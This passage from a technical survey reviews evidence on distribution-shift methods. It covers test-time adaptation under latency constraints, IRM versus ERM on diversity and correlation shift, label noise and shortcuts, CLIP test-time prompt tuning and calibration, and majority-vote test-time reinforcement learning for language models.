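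These results weaken the earlier recommendation in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) to choose all settings on held-out corruptions from ImageNet-C and reuse them on other datasets. Rusak and colleagues had found that final accuracy depends crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, for every model and method they studied. A fixed protocol makes comparisons fairer because nobody tunes on the test set. For a user, how well the chosen settings work depends on how closely the user's data stream resembles the one used for tuning, including in length.

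Medical imaging has the same difficulty. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) reports that entropy and consistency fluctuate so much under shift and noise that methods tuned on them perform unevenly across medical centres. It recommends methods that tolerate a wide range of settings, or that decide for each case whether to update, by how much and in which layers.

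MIRA is a step in the second direction. It adds random noise to the weights of the network's last layer and gives less influence to images whose predictions are sensitive to the noise. For each unlabelled batch, it tries 16 amounts of noise and looks for the smallest that makes the noisy copies of the network disagree noticeably while still mostly choosing the same class. Adding MIRA to Tent raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 36.6% to 39.5%. But no ImageNet-C batch met both conditions at the default thresholds, so the choice depended on the first condition alone, and using a coarser list of nine amounts lowered accuracy by a full percentage point. The learning rate, which caused the damage in the two-class example, is still set to a fixed value that differs between datasets.

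### When the data do not wait

Test-time adaptation takes time even when the method is well tuned. ERM and IRM add no computation at prediction time, and batch-normalization adaptation adds very little. Tent also computes gradients, and some other methods run the network many times per image. Standard benchmarks don't account for this delay because the next batch waits until the method has finished, whereas a car's camera keeps recording.

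*Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) presents a protocol in which batches arrive exactly as fast as the source model can process them, whether or not the method has finished adapting. A method that takes three times as long adapts to the first batch, misses the second and third, and adapts to the fourth. A second copy of the model labels the missed batches. For Tent, this copy is the most recently adapted version, so the missed batches still benefit from earlier updates.

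The next table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 on the most severe corruptions of ImageNet-C, with one corruption at a time. SHOT updates the feature extractor to make each prediction confident while keeping the predicted classes varied. DDA uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to clean up each picture.

| Method | Data wait | Data keep coming |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 18.0% |
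| Batch-normalization adaptation | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| SHOT | 40.1% | 40.9% |
| Tent | 42.7% | 38.4% |
| SAR | 43.8% | 36.6% |
| CoTTA | 38.5% | 32.0% |
| EATA | 48.0% | 44.4% |
| MEMO | 23.7% | 18.1% |
| DDA | 35.6% | 18.0% |

SAR goes from slightly ahead of Tent to slightly behind it, and both fall behind SHOT, which is several years older than SAR. CoTTA ends up below batch-normalization adaptation. DDA loses its advantage because it is about 810 times slower than the source model and so adapts to only one of the 782 batches in each corruption. EATA stays in first place, perhaps because it skips the update for many images.

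Kim and colleagues repeated the test and got a similar result for Tent. Its accuracy fell from 42.71% to 38.97% on ImageNet-C and from 41.84% to 40.74% on ImageNet-R. MIRA's lead over Tent on ImageNet-C shrank from 2.3 points to 1.0. Even after this moderate loss, Tent's accuracy on ImageNet-C is still about 20 points above the source model's.

Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) point out in *Tempora* that the protocol is still rather lenient. It assumes that a second copy of the model can run alongside the first without slowing it down, which may not be possible on a phone or drone. It also rounds delays up to a whole number of batches, so if batches arrive every 100 milliseconds, a method that needs 101 milliseconds misses half of them, the same as one that needs 200. And it ties the speed of the data to the speed of the model, although a camera's frame rate doesn't depend on the model that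 processes its images.

Tempora measures delays in milliseconds instead and covers three situations. In the first, batches arrive on a fixed schedule and a missed batch counts as entirely wrong. In the second, a user sends the next batch on receiving an answer, and an answer counts for less the longer it takes. In the third, adaptation has a total budget, as it would on a battery-powered drone, and the model stays frozen once the budget is used up.

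Missed batches are very costly in the first situation. The score is

$$U = \alpha\,\bar a$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of batches the method gets to and $\bar a$ its accuracy on those. If the source model keeps up with the stream and has accuracy $a_0$, adaptation pays only when $\bar a > a_0/\alpha$. Suppose a method reaches half the batches. On ImageNet-C, where $a_0$ is 18%, it needs an accuracy above 36%, which several methods achieve. With a source model that is right 56% of the time, it would need 112%, so no method could win. If Tent reached one batch in three with an accuracy of 42.7%, it would score 14%, less than the source model, although it beats the source model easily under the protocol of Alfarra and colleagues.

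The number of batches Tent can adapt to depends on the hardware and the network. Alfarra and colleagues found that it could adapt to only a third of them, while Kim and colleagues, using a smaller ResNet, measured a running time only 1.21 times that of the source model.

Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C under 16 time constraints, making 240 comparisons. CMF, a method from 2024, had the highest accuracy on most corruptions when time was unlimited. Under the time constraints, it lost 211 of the 240 comparisons, and its score was 15% below the winner's on average. The winner varied with the corruption and the constraint, and the rankings differed more from the usual ones as the time limits tightened. Rankings were similarly unstable in more than 750 evaluations with other datasets, networks and hardware.

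## Whether the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift

IRM targets correlation shift, in which the link between a spurious feature and the label changes across domains. But in most of the datasets where IRM tied with ERM or lost to it, the domains differ in appearance. When a model trained on photographs and cartoons has to classify sketches, there may be no such spurious feature, in which case a method that removes them would not help. Defenders of invariance methods argue that the large comparisons tested them on the wrong problem. Checking this requires a way to measure how much of each kind of shift a dataset contains.

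### Measuring the two shifts

Ye and colleagues estimate diversity shift and correlation shift with a network trained to predict whether an example comes from the training or the test domains. The network reduces each picture to eight numbers, its features, and makes the prediction from these and the label. Ye and colleagues then estimate the density of the training and test pictures across the feature space. Regions that contain pictures from only one set count towards diversity shift. In regions that contain both, differences between the sets in how labels relate to features count towards correlation shift. Sampling the classes equally removes any label shift.

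| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| NICO | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| CelebA | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |

The first five datasets, four of which belong to DomainBed, have almost no measured correlation shift, which is good evidence for the defenders. The last three have correlation shift by design. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. In NICO, the task is to tell animals from vehicles. Ye and colleagues selected the pictures so that most training animals are in forests or on grass and most training vehicles are on snow or beaches, and reversed this in the test set.

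However, the estimates are rough, and the one for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum of 1. For the three designed datasets, the correlation shift can also be calculated directly from the number of pictures in each group. It is 0.75 for Colored MNIST, which has the same percentages as the cow and camel example, 0.44 for CelebA and 0.86 for NICO. NICO therefore has the largest calculated shift of the three but the smallest estimate, perhaps because snowy scenes differ from one another and the network treats many backgrounds as new.

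The zeros for PACS and Terra Incognita are uncertain for a related reason. If a network can already recognize a sketch by its style, learning that some link between features and labels has changed helps it little, so the method could easily miss a correlation shift in such a dataset.

### Which methods win on which kind of shift

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other algorithms on seven of these datasets. They used DomainBed's hyperparameter search and, for the photographs, a smaller network, ResNet-18. The table gives test accuracy. During training, RSC mutes the features the network relies on most, which forces the network to use others.

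| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Group DRO | ARM | RSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.5 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| Office-Home | 63.3 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.6 | 42.0 | 40.7 | 36.8 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Colored MNIST | 29.9 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 32.5 | 34.6 | 28.6 |
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 85.9 |
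| NICO | 72.1 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 67.3 | 74.3 |

Each algorithm gained a point for every dataset on which its accuracy was above the standard error range around ERM's, and lost a point for every dataset on which it was below that range. On the first four datasets, which test diversity shift, RSC and two other algorithms beat ERM on points. On the last three, only V-REx and Group DRO did. No algorithm beat ERM on both kinds of shift. The points are a crude measure, since two of the three winners on diversity shift had a lower average accuracy than ERM.

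IRM averages 73.0% accuracy on the three datasets with correlation shift, compared with 63.1% for ERM, but the entire gain comes from Colored MNIST, where Ye and colleagues used test labels to choose the hyperparameters. On the other two, CelebA and NICO, none of the 15 algorithms beats ERM by two standard errors of the difference, and ARM is clearly worse than ERM on NICO.

This result is harder for the defenders to explain than a tie on PACS, because NICO contains the reversal that IRM was designed for. The background alone would classify 96% of the training pictures correctly, but only 10% of the test pictures. ERM still classified 72.1% of the test pictures correctly, so it had mostly learned to recognize the objects. Pretraining on ImageNet can't be the reason, because Ye and colleagues trained the networks for NICO from random weights. The two training domains were also very similar.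 The background alone would classify 98% of the pictures correctly in one and 95% in the other, so IRM had little variation between domains to learn from.

### Wrong labels make the shortcut cheaper

Colored MNIST also differs from these photographs in that a quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, argue that such noise pushes ERM towards spurious features.

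Suppose there are 1,000 training photographs of cows and camels, and the animal's shape always identifies it, while the landscape does so in 95% of them. A large network can fit all the labels by learning either rule and memorizing the exceptions. With clean labels, the shape rule has no exceptions and the landscape rule has 50. If a random 25% of the labels are flipped, the shape rule has 250 exceptions and the landscape rule has 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 950 = 275, so the shape rule's advantage shrinks from 50 exceptions to 25.

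For $n$ examples, a spurious feature that is right with probability $\gamma$, and a share $\eta$ of flipped labels, the advantage is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$. Gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, and memorizing an exception requires extra weight. Qiao and Low prove for linear models with more features than examples that the spurious solution very probably has the smaller weights if

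$$\lVert w_{\mathrm{inv}}\rVert^2 - \lVert w_{\mathrm{spu}}\rVert^2 \;\ge\; n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

The left side measures how much more weight the invariant rule needs than the spurious one, and $C$ is the average weight needed to memorize an example. Noise lowers the right side, which makes the condition easier to meet. More data raises the right side, which makes the condition harder to meet, and in simulations more data did reduce errors on examples where the spurious feature was wrong.

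IRMv1 can make memorization harder. For one example, let $\phi$ be the logit in favour of its given label and $\sigma(\phi)$ the corresponding probability. The IRMv1 gradient is then the ERM gradient multiplied by

$$\alpha = 1 + 2\lambda\,\phi\,(1-\sigma(\phi))\,(\phi\,\sigma(\phi) - 1)$$

With $\lambda = 100$, this factor is negative when the model gives the label a probability between just over 50% and 78%. In that range, training lowers the model's confidence in the label, which discourages it from memorizing a wrong label. Above 78% the factor is positive again, which fits the earlier point that a perfect fit removes the penalty. The formula treats each example as its own domain, whereas IRMv1 averages the gradient over a domain before squaring it.

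On Colored MNIST, ERM was competitive when there was almost no label noise, but IRM and V-REx outperformed it by more as the noise increased. With 25% noise and strong penalties, IRM and V-REx had not memorized most of the wrong labels after 20,000 training steps, while ERM and Group DRO had. A perfect fit to the training data would have satisfied both the IRM and V-REx penalties, but training with them did not reach one.

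Qiao and Low then tested for the same advantage on photographs. Waterbirds+ contains land and water birds, mostly in front of the matching background, and CelebA+ uses the hair-colour task. Each dataset has two training domains with slightly different correlations. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, such as water birds on land, with and without 10% label noise.

| Method | Waterbirds+, no added noise | Waterbirds+, 10% noise | CelebA+, no added noise | CelebA+, 10% noise |
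|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 ± 0.4 | 64.6 ± 0.5 | 71.7 ± 2.9 | 65.4 ± 1.9 |
| IRM | 78.5 ± 0.8 | 63.3 ± 0.5 | 75.4 ± 4.3 | 62.4 ± 2.5 |
| V-REx | 78.3 ± 0.3 | 66.6 ± 0.9 | 73.9 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 2.0 |
| Group DRO | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 65.6 ± 0.8 | 71.9 ± 2.0 | 61.7 ± 1.7 |

V-REx leads in both columns with noise, as the theory would predict. Its 1.0-point lead on Waterbirds+ is about the size of the errors, but its 4.5-point lead on CelebA+ is more than twice their size. IRM trails ERM in both columns. When the four groups were the training domains, V-REx also trailed ERM on both noisy datasets, by two to three points. On four DomainBed datasets with 10% or 25% noise, IRM was less accurate than ERM in all eight comparisons. Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and their labels, matched or beat ERM in all eight, although it has no special resistance to memorization.

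Qiao and Low suggest three reasons why the advantage disappeared. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, so they memorize less. A spurious feature in real data may be no easier to learn than the right one. Gender may be harder to recognize in a portrait than blond hair, whereas colour in Colored MNIST is much easier to detect than the shape of a digit. Finally, the spurious correlation differed by less than two percentage points between the training domains, compared with ten in Colored MNIST.

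### What pretraining has already supplied

Pretraining can also hide differences between algorithms. A network pretrained on ImageNet has been trained on over a million labelled photographs, so a test domain of photographs is hardly new to it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, tested for this effect by training either all layers of a ResNet-50 or only the last layer on the training domains. If accuracy in the new domain came from the training domains, training all layers should give higher accuracy. On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy and training all layers gave 65.5%. On the sketches in PACS, which look least like ImageNet, training all layers gave accuracy 31 points higher.

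The pattern disappeared when Yu and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet images without labels. On Office-Home, training the whole network then gave 57.3% accuracy, while training only the last layer gave 43.4%. For comparisons, they recommend using such networks, or training from scratch if the dataset is large enough.

Under the new protocol, RSC rose from seventh to second among ten algorithms, while Fishr, which matches gradients across domains, fell from third to eighth. IRM's average over five datasets had been 2.1 points below ERM's, but the gap was only 0.2 points with either of two networks pretrained without labels. When trained from scratch, IRM and ERM both scored 33.3% on DomainNet. On NICO++, a larger successor to NICO, IRM scored 48.7% and ERM scored 49.1%.

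The leak doesn't fully explain IRM's improvement. Two thirds of its earlier deficit relative to ERM came from DomainNet, where Yu and colleagues also trained for 15,000 steps because the loss had not converged after DomainBed's 5,000. Longer training may have helped IRM as much as the change of starting weights. In the cleaner comparison, IRM only matched ERM, and the weight-averaging method SWAD came first with all three pretrained networks.

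### Molecules and other graphs

The same question arises for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. GOOD's *Leaderboard* lists separate results for covariate shift and "concept" shift, its term for a change in the relationship between features and labels. The HIV dataset contains real molecules, Motif contains artificial graphs, and CMNIST is a graph version of Colored MNIST. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over ten runs.

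| Dataset, by domain | ERM, covariate | IRM, covariate | ERM, concept | IRM, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, by scaffold | 69.6 ± 2.4 | 70.2 ± 2.8 | 72.5 ± 1.3 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
| HIV, by size | 59.2 ± 2.3 | 59.9 ± 1.6 | 61.9 ± 2.3 | Failed to fit |
| Motif, by base graph | 63.8 ± 10.4 | 59.9 ± 11.5 | 81.3 ± 0.7 | 80.4 ± 0.8 |
| Motif, by size | 53.5 ± 4.1 | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 70.8 ± 0.8 | 70.2 ± 0.6 |
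| CMNIST, by colour | 27.8 ± 3.2 | 29.0 ± 2.1 | 42.9 ± 0.7 | 42.7 ± 0.7 |

IRM is within one standard deviation of ERM in eight of the nine comparisons. It scores slightly below ERM in all four of its results in the concept-shift columns, where it should do best if the type of shift explained its poor record.

Some methods designed for graphs gain a lot under concept shift. One of them, DIR, scores 74.4 on the HIV molecules sorted by size, 12.5 points above ERM. But it scores 14 points below ERM on the coloured digits under concept shift. A method can beat ERM under correlation shift, but it is hard to predict from these results which one will.

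### How common harmful correlations are

NICO, CelebA and Colored MNIST contain strong correlation shift because researchers arranged the data that way. How much this matters in practice depends on how often such shifts occur naturally. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* notes that the NICO++ researchers measured earlier datasets and found only a narrow range of shifts in them.

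Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, propose testing benchmarks with many trained models. On most benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on the new domain, a pattern called accuracy on the line. A harmful spurious feature should break this pattern, because relying on it raises accuracy on familiar data and lowers it in the new domain. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift reveals this reliance. They found in an audit that most leading datasets still show the pattern, and they conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They list a few suitable datasets and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change correlations.

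The audit is the best evidence for the defenders' reply, but it also supports the case for ERM. If datasets from real hospitals and cameras rarely contain a harmful reversal, the people who run such systems may rarely need protection from one. Salaudeen, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, answers that some critical situations require more robustness than standard training on very large datasets provides.

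Averages may also hide the harm. Suppose 80% of the test pictures show animals in their usual surroundings. One model gets 80% of these right and 60% of the others, for an average of 76%. A second model relies more on the background and gets 90% and 40% right, for an average of 80%. The second looks more robust, although it is much worse on the unusual pictures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples on which models that did better on familiar data did worse. They found such groups, and some made up more than half of the test set.

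Any search for examples on which good models fail is bound to find a few, but groups this large, with related content, are unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that harmful correlations are more common than average scores imply. We would still need to compare training methods on the same groups to know whether IRM would do better on those examples.

Where a harmful correlation does exist, more varied data may be a simpler remedy. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When the new domain had the usual link between colour and label, the baseline methods still did far worse in the domain where that link is reversed than in the typical one. The gap was much smaller when the link was also reversed in the new domain. Adding data from one hospital or camera where the shortcut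 fails could therefore help more than a new training objective, if such data can be found.

Identifying the shortcut is often difficult. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested methods for correcting models that rely on shortcuts, using several datasets. With correct labels for the shortcut, the model with the best validation score also did best on the test set, although some corrected models did worse than the uncorrected one. When an automatic method supplied the labels, choosing a model by its validation score was little better than choosing at random.

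The defenders are right that a tie on PACS is weak evidence against IRM. But their argument doesn't account for IRM's large losses on WILDS, where the shifts are real and users would have had to accept the lower scores, or for its failure to beat ERM on NICO and the graph datasets, where the correlations did change. A sensible case for IRM would need evidence that a particular correlation is likely to break, several training domains in which its strength clearly differs, and a way to choose the penalty without test labels. None of the real datasets here clearly meets all three conditions.

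## Whether the findings carry over to large pretrained models

Most of the evidence on adaptation comes from networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Many models in use now are trained much more broadly, including large language models and vision-language models, which match pictures with text. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that label-free adaptation can raise the accuracy of both kinds, sometimes by a lot, but can also make them overconfident or ruin them. None of these studies compares an invariance penalty with plain fine-tuning in a large model, so the evidence on IRM still comes from smaller networks. An earlier result gives a reason to doubt that IRM would help large models, because a perfect fit to the training data removes the penalty, and large models easily fit small fine-tuning sets.

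### Test-time prompt tuning

CLIP, the vision-language model used in most of this work, turns an image into a list of numbers $v$ and a short text into a list $t$ of the same length. To classify an image, it compares $v$ with the list $t_c$ for each class $c$, computed from a text such as "a photo of a cow" or "a photo of a camel". The probability of class $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\cos(v, t_c)/\tau)$, where $\cos$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The words before the class name are the prompt, and changing them changes every $t_c$.

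Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, adapt the prompt to each picture. Their method, TPT,

1. makes 63 random crops of the picture, which gives 64 "views" including the original;
2. computes the class probabilities for every view;
3. keeps the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, since a crop that misses the animal usually gives an uncertain prediction;
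4. averages the probabilities over the views it kept;
5. takes one gradient step on the numbers that represent the prompt's four words, to lower the entropy of that average;
6. classifies the original picture with the new prompt, then restores the old one.

Tent lowers the entropy of each prediction, whereas TPT, like MEMO, lowers the entropy of the average prediction across views of an image. Suppose the model gives "cow" a probability of 90% on one view and 10% on another. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. If the model gave "cow" 90% on both views, the average would have an entropy of only 0.33. The loss is therefore low when the predictions are confident and agree.

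Shu and colleagues tested TPT on four variants of ImageNet: newly collected photographs, photographs that an older network misclassified, artistic renderings and sketches. TPT raised the average accuracy of a CLIP vision transformer from 57.2% to 60.8%. On ten datasets with narrower subjects, such as pets, cars and satellite images, the average rose from 63.6% to 65.1%.

### Small gains and growing confidence

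Many later papers reported improvements over TPT, but most copied the baseline scores from earlier papers, which had used different checkpoints and prompts. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran 15 methods on 15 datasets with the same models, prompt and data order. Eight adapt to one picture at a time, as TPT does, and the other seven carry information forward from earlier pictures.

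The table shows some of their results for a CLIP ResNet-50. C-TPT adds a term to TPT's loss to limit the model's confidence. ZERO skips the gradient step and takes a vote among the most confident views. BoostAdapter and ECALP use the features of earlier test images. The last column gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on the specialized datasets. A model that is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 90% has a gap of ten points.

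| Method | Accuracy, specialized datasets | Accuracy, ImageNet variants | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 55.8% | 40.7% | 5.7 |
| TPT | 57.8% | 43.8% | 11.3 |
| C-TPT | 57.4% | 42.7% | 6.6 |
| ZERO | 55.8% | 44.2% | – |
| BoostAdapter | 58.6% | 44.9% | 17.3 |
| ECALP | 59.4% | 42.5% | 32.2 |

Adaptation helps here, but three years of work after TPT added at most 1.6 points to TPT's average on either group of datasets. Calibration error rose for every method Sheng and colleagues could measure, and ECALP, the most accurate method on the specialized datasets, had by far the largest error. Anyone who uses the model's confidence to decide which pictures a person should check could be worse off with ECALP than with plain CLIP, despite ECALP's higher accuracy. Lowering entropy naturally leads to overconfidence, and *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective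 from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) points out that it can produce confident wrong answers even when the views agree with the original picture.

The gains also depend on the source model. On SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss, TPT raised accuracy on the specialized datasets from 73.9% to 74.1%, and the other seven single-picture methods all lowered it. ZERO lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on those datasets but raised it by 5.1 points on the ImageNet variants. Sheng and colleagues also tested TeCoA, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture designed to fool a model. Every single-picture method they reported for TeCoA except C-TPT lowered accuracy, but most of the methods that use earlier pictures raised it, by up to 5.0 points.

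Some methods greatly improved on plain CLIP in only one respect, resistance to adversarial attacks. Under attack, CLIP's accuracy on the specialized datasets was 1.8% and TPT's was 1.9%, but ZERO's was 37.7%. Random crops probably disrupt the attacker's changes, and a vote can use the predictions on those crops directly. However, the attacks were designed against unadapted CLIP, so an attacker who knew about the vote might do better.

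### Which part of the method does the work

ZERO's results raise the question of whether the gradient step is needed. In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) varied one stage of the procedure at a time on the hard photographs, with the averaged prediction as the final answer. Choosing which views to keep raised accuracy by 18.9 points, the way of combining them raised it by 2.1, and the gradient step lowered it by 0.03. Part of the 18.9-point gain only makes up for the damage from bad crops, since the full procedure is about 12 points more accurate than plain CLIP on these photographs.

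With two classes, it is easy to see why the step has so little effect. If a view gives "cow" the probability $p$, and the average over $N$ views is $\bar p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that view's logit is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\,p(1-p)\,\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 for a view with 60% confidence and 0.01 for one with 99%. The method keeps only the most confident views, which contribute least to the update. The update does matter in TPT, which classifies the original picture and relies on the prompt to carry over information from the crops. But using the crops' predictions directly takes less computation and is more accurate on these photographs. Sheng and colleagues measured 59.8% for ZERO and 54.8% for TPT with a vision transformer.

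Entropy is also a poor guide for choosing views in the cases where a better choice could help. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that at least one view was right in 49% to 73% of the method's errors. A correct view had lower entropy than an incorrect one 79% of the time across all images, but only 50% of the time among these errors, which is no better than chance. Ranking views partly by how much of the image they contain raised average accuracy over 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2%, though this rule had two tuned settings and the baseline had none.

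Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 methods in tests that included the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. Among the methods in the next table, TPS adjusts the text features $t_c$ directly, and OnZeta tracks how often each class has appeared. Tent, SAR and DeYO adjust the normalization layers, as in the older work on image classifiers.

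| Method | ImageNet variants | Specialized datasets | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPT | 59.9% | 65.0% | 25.6% |
| TPS | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| ZERO | 60.9% | 64.1% | 23.0% |
| R-TPT | 59.6% | 64.0% | 4.5% |
| Tent | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.9% |
| SAR | 57.5% | 63.9% | 31.6% |
| DeYO | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

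The best method differs in each column. R-TPT, a variant of TPT designed to resist adversarial attacks, helps on the ImageNet variants but loses 21 points on corrupted images. Adjusting the normalization layers still works best on corruptions, where it also worked for smaller networks, but does little elsewhere.

Sorting test images by class, which had made Tent collapse on ordinary classifiers, did not cause a collapse with CLIP. However, most methods gained little over CLIP without adaptation and did worse as the sorting became more extreme. Accumulating updates across images was as harmful as before. When Huang and colleagues stopped resetting TPT's prompt after each image, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

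### Rewarding the majority answer

A language model can also learn from test questions without seeing the answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, sample 64 answers to each question and treat the most common one as correct. Each sampled answer $\hat y_i$ gets the reward

$$R(\hat y_i) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat y_i \text{ is the majority answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

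and reinforcement learning then makes rewarded answers more likely. The cycle repeats with new samples from the updated model. The table gives accuracy before and after training on each benchmark's own questions. The first three are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
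| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

These gains are far larger than those for CLIP. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy it reached when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the true answers to the same questions. Training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on the others, so the model did more than memorize its own majority answers.

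Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smallest model got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions right but 32.5% of the second-hardest group. Its responses to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens (pieces of words), and the limit was 3,072. After training on those questions, it averaged 624 tokens per response and got 71.2% right. A model that does worse on easy questions than on hard ones probably has trouble finishing or stating its answer, and a majority reward can fix that without improving its mathematics.

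### When the majority is wrong

A two-way question shows which way the reward pushes. Suppose the model's samples are independent and each is right with probability $p$. Write $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the logit of the right answer. With many samples, the majority is right if $p$ is above 50%. The expected reward is then $p$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, so training raises $z$. If $p$ is below 50%, the expected reward is $1-p$, the slope is $-p(1-p)$, and training lowers $z$. With a learning rate of 5, the probability of a right answer changes as follows:

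| Updates | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 83% | 17% |
| 2 | 91% | 9% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% |

The reward rises equally in both cases, so a rising reward doesn't show which is happening. Tent, which lowers entropy directly, pushes the model in the same directions.

If 70% of the questions on a test are of the first kind and 30% of the second, average accuracy rises from 54% towards 70%. If the shares are reversed, it falls from 46% towards 30%. The original model's majority vote would reach the same 70% or 30% without any training. In one of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, however, the trained model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the original model's majority vote, so what the model learned from some questions must have helped it answer others.

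*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may miss the most probable answer by chance. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time produces a wrong majority in 32% of samples of five answers, but in only about 5% of samples of 65. If the model is right only 40% of the time, larger samples increase the error rate of the majority vote, from 68% with five answers to about 95% with 65.

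The problem is milder on open-ended questions. On AIME, the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and see it as a main reason why TTRL works on hard questions. But suppose the right answer is 12, and ten samples contain 15 three times, 12 once and six other numbers once each. Six of the ten rewards are correct, and the scatter weakens the influence of the wrong majority, but the only answer that training encourages is still 15.

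Answers can scatter less on four-option questions, which may be why the gains on GPQA were small and one model lost accuracy. The gains also depend on difficulty. When Zuo and colleagues trained the smallest model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest and 17 on the hardest. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the majority answer on complex reasoning tasks can reflect a systematic error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a wrong majority answer gains a larger share of the vote with each round, and proposes checking answers with an external tool before rewarding them.

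Longer training risks collapse, since a model that gave the same answer to every question would always earn the full reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found early gains comparable to those from true labels, but models later began to favour consistent answers over correct ones. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes models that grew more certain without lasting gains in accuracy, and then collapsed. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), every tested method that takes its reward from the model itself eventually failed, whatever the settings. The paper still considers such rewards useful for test-time training, where they can draw out knowledge the model already has.

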